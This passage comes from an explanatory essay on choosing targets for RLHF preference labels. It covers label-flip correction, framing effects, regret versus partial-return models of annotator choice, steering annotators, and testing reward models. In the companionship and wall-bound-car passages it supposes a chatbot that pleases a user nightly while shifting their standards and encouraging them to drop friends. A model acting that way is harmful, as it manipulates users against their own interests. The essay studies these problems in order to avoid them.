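where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. For C against A in the "keep" frame, this is 30%, because 30% of annotators choose A anyway. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flipped label among $n$ comparisons requires gaps of about $\log n$. For 10,000 comparisons this is 9.2, which means that annotators choose the better response 99.99% of the time.

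The method can improve training even when it misses most of the flips. The table shows how often another reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO is a competing method that also adjusts individual labels.

| Labels flipped at random | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, given the true rate | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
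|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Reliability-weighted DPO detected only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. It also beat ordinary DPO with a win rate of 52.8% when the researchers flipped no labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from noise already in the dataset, or from a general effect on training.

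All these methods work poorly when errors follow a pattern the methods don't model. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, which biased the direction of the learned scores. Their method's error in direction was 0.57, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels. Every other correction they tested had an error between 0.57 and 0.59, about the same as ordinary DPO.

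Treating bias as noise can make the bias worse. Suppose the word "keep" has raised C's share from 35% to 70%, and a developer mistakes this for random noise with a flip rate of 20%. The correction moves the estimate further from 50%, to $(0.7-0.2)/0.6$, or 83%.

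## Choosing a target, collecting labels for it and testing the model

The right target depends on what people will use the language model for. Summaries, buying advice and companionship differ in whom a bad response affects and how soon anyone can tell it was bad, so a company may reasonably choose a different target for each.

### What each target leaves out

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Three of them are close to the targets in this debate.

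A system can observe revealed preferences, but Gabriel points out that people sometimes choose things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may want little because they have learned to expect little. Choices also contain hardly any information about rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

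Informed preferences, a concept close to true preference, are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Gabriel, drawing on Hume, objects that a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or someone else. Correcting annotators' mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless target.

A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. Gabriel includes health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, so interests cover more than experienced utility. He thinks people disagree less about these basics than about what it is rational to want. But knowing people's interests doesn't settle conflicts between them, since stealing may be in the thief's interest.

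Gabriel prefers principles that let people direct an AI system within limits, such as a ban on harming others. He adds that people reasonably disagree about such principles, so the process for choosing them has to be fair.

### Four questions about a use

Gabriel's objections matter more for some uses than others. A taste for short sentences rarely harms anyone, whereas a taste for flattery might. Four questions help a developer to see which objections apply:

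1. Who bears the consequences of a bad response?
2. Can anyone observe how things turned out?
3. How strongly do frames conflict when the developer randomises them?
4. Who, if anyone, may overrule a person's choice?

| | Style of summaries | Buying advice | Long-running companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the consequences | The reader, at once | The buyer, over days or weeks | The user and people close to them, over months |
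| Observable outcomes | Yes, the reading itself | Mostly | Slowly, and the system may change the user's standards |
| Conflict between frames | Probably weak | Strong for A against C | Probably strong |
| Who may overrule | Nobody, on style | The developer, on false claims | The user in advance, and the developer to prevent serious harm |
| Suggested target | Revealed choice | Experienced utility, or true preference if outcomes take too long | True preference, checked against experienced utility |

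Revealed choice works well for the style of summaries because readers experience it as they choose. Accuracy needs a separate check, since a reader can't see that a summary has left out an important caveat. After removing inaccurate summaries, the developer can ask readers which of two they would rather read, compare every pair equally often, and rank the summaries by Borda count. A few cycles in these preferences do little damage. If rewording the question reverses many choices, readers may have no settled taste, and a setting for length or tone would serve them better than a single top-ranked summary.

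In the invented example about buying advice, changing the frame moves A's share against C by 35 percentage points, so choices depend heavily on the wording. Buyers' reports of their experience are available within four days, and their total favours B. It makes sense to use those reports, along with a record of whether the product did what the buyer needed.

When advice takes years to play out, as career advice does, the developer can aim for true preference by giving annotators a fact-check before they choose. If an informed buyer still wants the warm answer, the language model can explain the drawbacks and let the buyer decide.

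Outcome reports are expensive to collect, but a developer can use a small random sample of them to choose a cheaper question for annotators. For example, some annotators could say which answer they would keep, and others which adviser they would hire again. The developer can then use the question whose replies better predict the sampled outcomes.

The buyer's experience is an incomplete target when advice affects someone else. A landlord who asks how to raise the rent may be delighted with the answer, but the ratings would not include the tenant's experience.

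**Companionship.** Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may choose whichever reply is most pleasant at the time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then daily user counts for the company, and finally quarterly revenue. A reward model trained on the user's nightly choices could start the same process.

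Mood ratings alone are not a good substitute. A lonely user may feel better each evening while losing touch with friends, or may come to expect less from other people. The developer could ask users what they want from the chatbot at the start and again every few weeks outside the conversation. Randomly timed mood reports and occasional questions about friendships would show whether the chatbot is helping.

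If a user's choice tonight conflicts with a wish they stated last month, the earlier wish does not automatically take priority, because the user may have learned something since. But the chatbot may have influenced tonight's choice, so there is reason to ask the user again when they are not talking to it. A developer that earns money from longer conversations should not be the only judge of whether those conversations do harm.

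### When annotators judge by a norm

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers confuse judgements of how well a response meets a particular norm, such as helpfulness, with preferences that take everything into account. For example, a vegetarian asked which of two steak recipes is more helpful can pick the one with better instructions. On this view, the label fits none of the three targets, because it doesn't record what the vegetarian would choose to cook, would want after correcting mistakes or would enjoy eating.

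The description is plausible for much RLHF data, because annotators often work from written rules about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also explains why a developer might ignore some sincere preferences. An annotator may enjoy insults about a minority but recognise that a good assistant should not write them. For narrow systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the general standard for a good assistant with criteria specific to the task.

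Edelman and colleagues add that preferences leave out people's reasons. Someone may rank career above relationships out of ambition or by giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. Like Armstrong, they argue that correcting preferences requires norms from outside those preferences.

The strongest reply is that asking annotators to apply a norm, such as helpfulness, changes what they judge but still leaves the developer to choose a target. Suppose 70% of annotators call answer C more helpful than A because they missed C's exaggerations. The developer could train the model to predict those judgements, the judgements annotators would make if they noticed the exaggerations, or whether the answers actually helped users. Judgements of helpfulness can also form cycles.

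This reply succeeds, but the norm is still useful. If the people affected have agreed that an adviser must not exaggerate, a developer can correct a label by appealing to that public standard, without claiming to know what the annotator really wants. Reaching that agreement is difficult. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals for representing values in more detail are still mostly theoretical. For now, a developer can settle the norm first, write it into the question, and then choose a target for the resulting judgements.

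### The question determines what the labels measure

The same person can give different, equally sincere replies about the same two answers, depending on the question.

| Question | Who replies | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would you keep? | Annotator | Revealed choice in the "keep" frame |
| Now that you have read the fact-check, which answer do you want? | Prospective buyer | Evidence of true preference |
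| How good is your day so far? | User who received one of the answers | Experienced utility at that moment |
| Which answer better meets our standard for advisers? | Trained annotator | A judgement about a norm |

In tasks with several steps, even "Which is better?" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the results so far or to the quality of the decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this distinction precise in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which compares two models of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour, called segments.

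In the partial-return model, people add up the rewards within each segment. If $G(x)$ is the total for segment $x$, then

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(G(x)-G(y)\big).$$

In the regret model, people ask how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*$ be the highest total reward still available from a given position. If every action has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret}(x) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[G(x)+V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

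$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(y)-\text{regret}(x)\big).$$

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. It starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. Here are two invented three-move segments:

| Segment (invented) | Reward so far | Best reward still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a coin and ends six moves from the goal | −2 | 44 | 3 |
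| Drives straight and ends two moves from the goal | −3 | 48 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the detour. The regret model predicts that 95% will choose the direct route.

When outcomes depend on luck, the regret model compares the expected value of the action taken with that of the best action. Suppose a €2 lottery ticket has a one in 1,000 chance of winning €1,000. Buying it loses €1 on average, so the regret is €1 whether or not the ticket wins. The partial return of a winning ticket is €998, so labels based on results would make buying it look excellent.

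Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made according to regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. Choices based on partial return are not always enough, for example when each segment contains only one step. In a grid-world experiment with people, the regret model predicted choices better than the partial return model and led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when annotators lack expertise.

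The distinction matters little when annotators compare two complete answers to one prompt, but it could matter a lot in a long conversation. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and another escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far. A companion chatbot is like the first car if it keeps a user entertained while encouraging them to drop their friends.

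The same problem arises when annotators compare unfinished reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an incomplete solution by imagining how it will continue. Two annotators may prefer different drafts if one expects the language model to recover and the other expects it to fail.

### Steering annotators towards a model

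Developers usually change the model to fit people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose so that their labels fit the model (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025, revised 2026).

Participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one above, then compared pairs of routes. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could check whether a reward function learned from the labels led to good play. They tested three interventions, each with a control group:

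- **Displaying the quantity.** The screen showed each route's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs.
- **Changing the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which reflected "better decision-making".

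| Intervention | People per group | Closer fit to partial return? | Closer fit to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then label the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then label a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The other game had a spaceship, a different map and different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired participants, and those trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained participants' preferences already fitted the regret model better than the preferences of people trained on partial return fitted the partial-return model.

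A closer fit usually led to a better reward function. But people trained on partial return in the original game matched that model more closely than the control group did, and their labels produced near-optimal play less often. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns, so matching a model more closely does not help if the model's labels contain too little information.

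Rewording a question can also shift labels in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted participants to consider the reward so far and the van's final position, including any effect of luck. Instead, the labels moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck. A developer should therefore pilot a question to check that annotators understand it as intended.

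These results come from small groups. The significance tests also compared individual labels, although each person supplied dozens of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of labels suggests.

### What annotators believe about the system

Annotators may also consider what they think the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A skilled driver should take the short road, but an unreliable one should not. An annotator who overestimates the system may therefore label the short road as better, which could lead the system to crash.

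Their model keeps the structure of the regret model but replaces perfect future behaviour with the behaviour the annotator expects. They tested the consequences with simulated annotators in a small grid with two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the annotators could be wrong about how often it did so.

| Average return | Agent never moves randomly | Agent moves randomly 50% of the time |
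|---|---|---|
| Annotators assume 0% | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| Annotators assume 50% | 3.47 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the better result in both columns, except when the true rate was 10%. In that case, labels that assumed no random moves worked better than labels that assumed the correct rate.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Some participants watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair had a faster drive and a more cautious one.

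After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only replies in which participants were extremely confident, so the result may not apply to ordinary labelling.

The researchers recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. For a chatbot that gives medical information, this could mean telling annotators how often it gets doses wrong. They might then prefer an answer that refers the user to a pharmacist over one that states a dose confidently.

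### When steering manufactures the preference

Steering people is a sound way to measure their preferences when it helps them report something that doesn't depend on the steering. In the delivery game, participants knew the rewards, and the interventions changed only how they used that information. Nobody tells annotators the true value of a chatbot's answer, so a developer can't assume that training annotators leaves their values unchanged.

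When annotators are trained to follow a model, a better fit afterwards is also not evidence that the model was right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people towards each of two conflicting models. If annotators can learn to follow either, their agreement with one mainly shows that the training worked.

Training can even remove cycles by instruction. Suppose the developer tells annotators to use the invented ratings from the section on annotators' mistakes, add up the points and choose the answer with the higher total:

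| Answer (invented data) | Accuracy | Balance | Warmth | Equal weights | Warmth counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

Annotators who follow either rule can't produce a cycle, and a reward model will fit their majorities easily. But B wins with equal weights, and C wins when warmth counts double. If the developer picked the weights, the labels measure how well annotators followed instructions. Such labels are legitimate when the target is an agreed norm, but the developer should not describe the result as users' preferences.

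How much a developer may steer annotators depends on the target. For revealed choice, the developer should specify the frame and not influence annotators further, since that would change the choices the model is supposed to match. For true preference, the developer can give annotators accurate and relevant information because it removes mistakes. This could include a typical video of the system's driving, but not one selected to make the system look good. For experienced utility, the developer can explain the rating scale but should not mention how much other users enjoyed the answer.

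A randomised check can reveal some preferences that annotator training has created. The developer trains a random half of the annotators, then asks both halves which answer they would want for themselves, without the checklist. If the two groups' choices differ, the training has changed more than how annotators apply the checklist. The developer can also ask annotators whether they accept the weights and let them propose others.

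### Tests that match the target

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score. It tests revealed choice directly if the held-out labels come from the intended people, frame and mix of responses. The highest achievable accuracy can be well below 100%. In the invented "keep" frame, a model that picked the majority's choice on every pair would match only 63% of individual labels, and no ranking can exceed 57%.

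A model that is perfect for another target can score low on the same test. The table compares four rankings, with each pair weighted equally. The last column shows how many pairs each ranking orders the same way as the buyers' four-day totals.

| Ranking (invented data) | Accuracy on "keep" labels | Accuracy on "discard" labels | Pairs that match buyers' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 57% | 45% | 2 of 3 |
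| A-B-C | 50% | 62% | 2 of 3 |
| C-B-A | 50% | 38% | 1 of 3 |
| B-A-C | 43% | 55% | 3 of 3 |

The ranking that matches the buyers' experience on every pair has the lowest accuracy on the "keep" labels, below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who chose between reward models by that accuracy would reject the one that best matches experienced utility. Accuracy is also insensitive to label corruption, as Wu's experiments showed.

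If the target is true preference, the developer can train the model on labels from one frame and test it on labels from another. Training on "keep" labels produces the ranking C-B-A, whose accuracy falls from 50% on those labels to 38% on "discard" labels. Training on "discard" labels produces A-B-C, whose accuracy falls from 62% on those labels to 50% on "keep" labels. Either drop shows that the frame affects the labels.

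Agreement across frames is necessary for this target but not sufficient, because annotators can make the same mistake in every frame. The developer can look for shared mistakes by adding a false claim to an otherwise good answer and checking whether its score falls, but there is no equivalent check for matters of taste.

If the target is experienced utility, testing the reward model requires a trial with users. The developer trains a language model with each candidate reward model, randomly assigns users to the language models and compares the users' outcomes. Testing the trained language models matters because training favours responses with unusually high scores, which may look nothing like the responses in the held-out pairs. A satisfaction rating at the end of the conversation is no substitute for measuring outcomes, since it barely distinguished the two shopping chatbots in the study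 by Liang and colleagues.

### Positive and negative prompts

A reward model can also respond to framing in the user's prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes a 2025 test of ten publicly available reward models. The researchers asked for the "greatest", "best" or "worst" thing ever, in one word. They then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply, which meant about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model. (A token is a word or a fragment of text.)

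With the positive prompts, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern for "greatest" and nine for "best". With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually.

The scores for "worst" were also not simply the reverse of those for "best". Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, as nonsense tokens should, but a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". The framing also affected an apparent bias towards common words. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, more frequent words scored significantly higher in two of the ten models on the "best" prompt and in eight on the "worst" prompt.

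The paper compares this with an experiment in which people chose between an ordinary holiday and one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks. They tended to pick the second holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. The invented "keep" and "discard" choices follow the same pattern.

The comparison with human framing effects is suggestive, but "best" and "worst" are different requests and should have different answers. One-word replies are also unlike normal chatbot use. The results show that scores depend on a prompt's wording in ways that can't be seen in a single accuracy figure, but they don't show that reward models reverse their rankings when the request stays the same.

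A developer can test whether a reward model's ranking of two options reverses when the question is reframed. Suppose a user has narrowed a purchase to two products, X and Y. One prompt asks which to buy, and the other asks which to rule out. If the model scores "buy X" higher than "buy Y", it should score "rule out Y" higher than "rule out X". Counting the failures requires no new labels, so the developer can check thousands of product pairs before using the scores for training.
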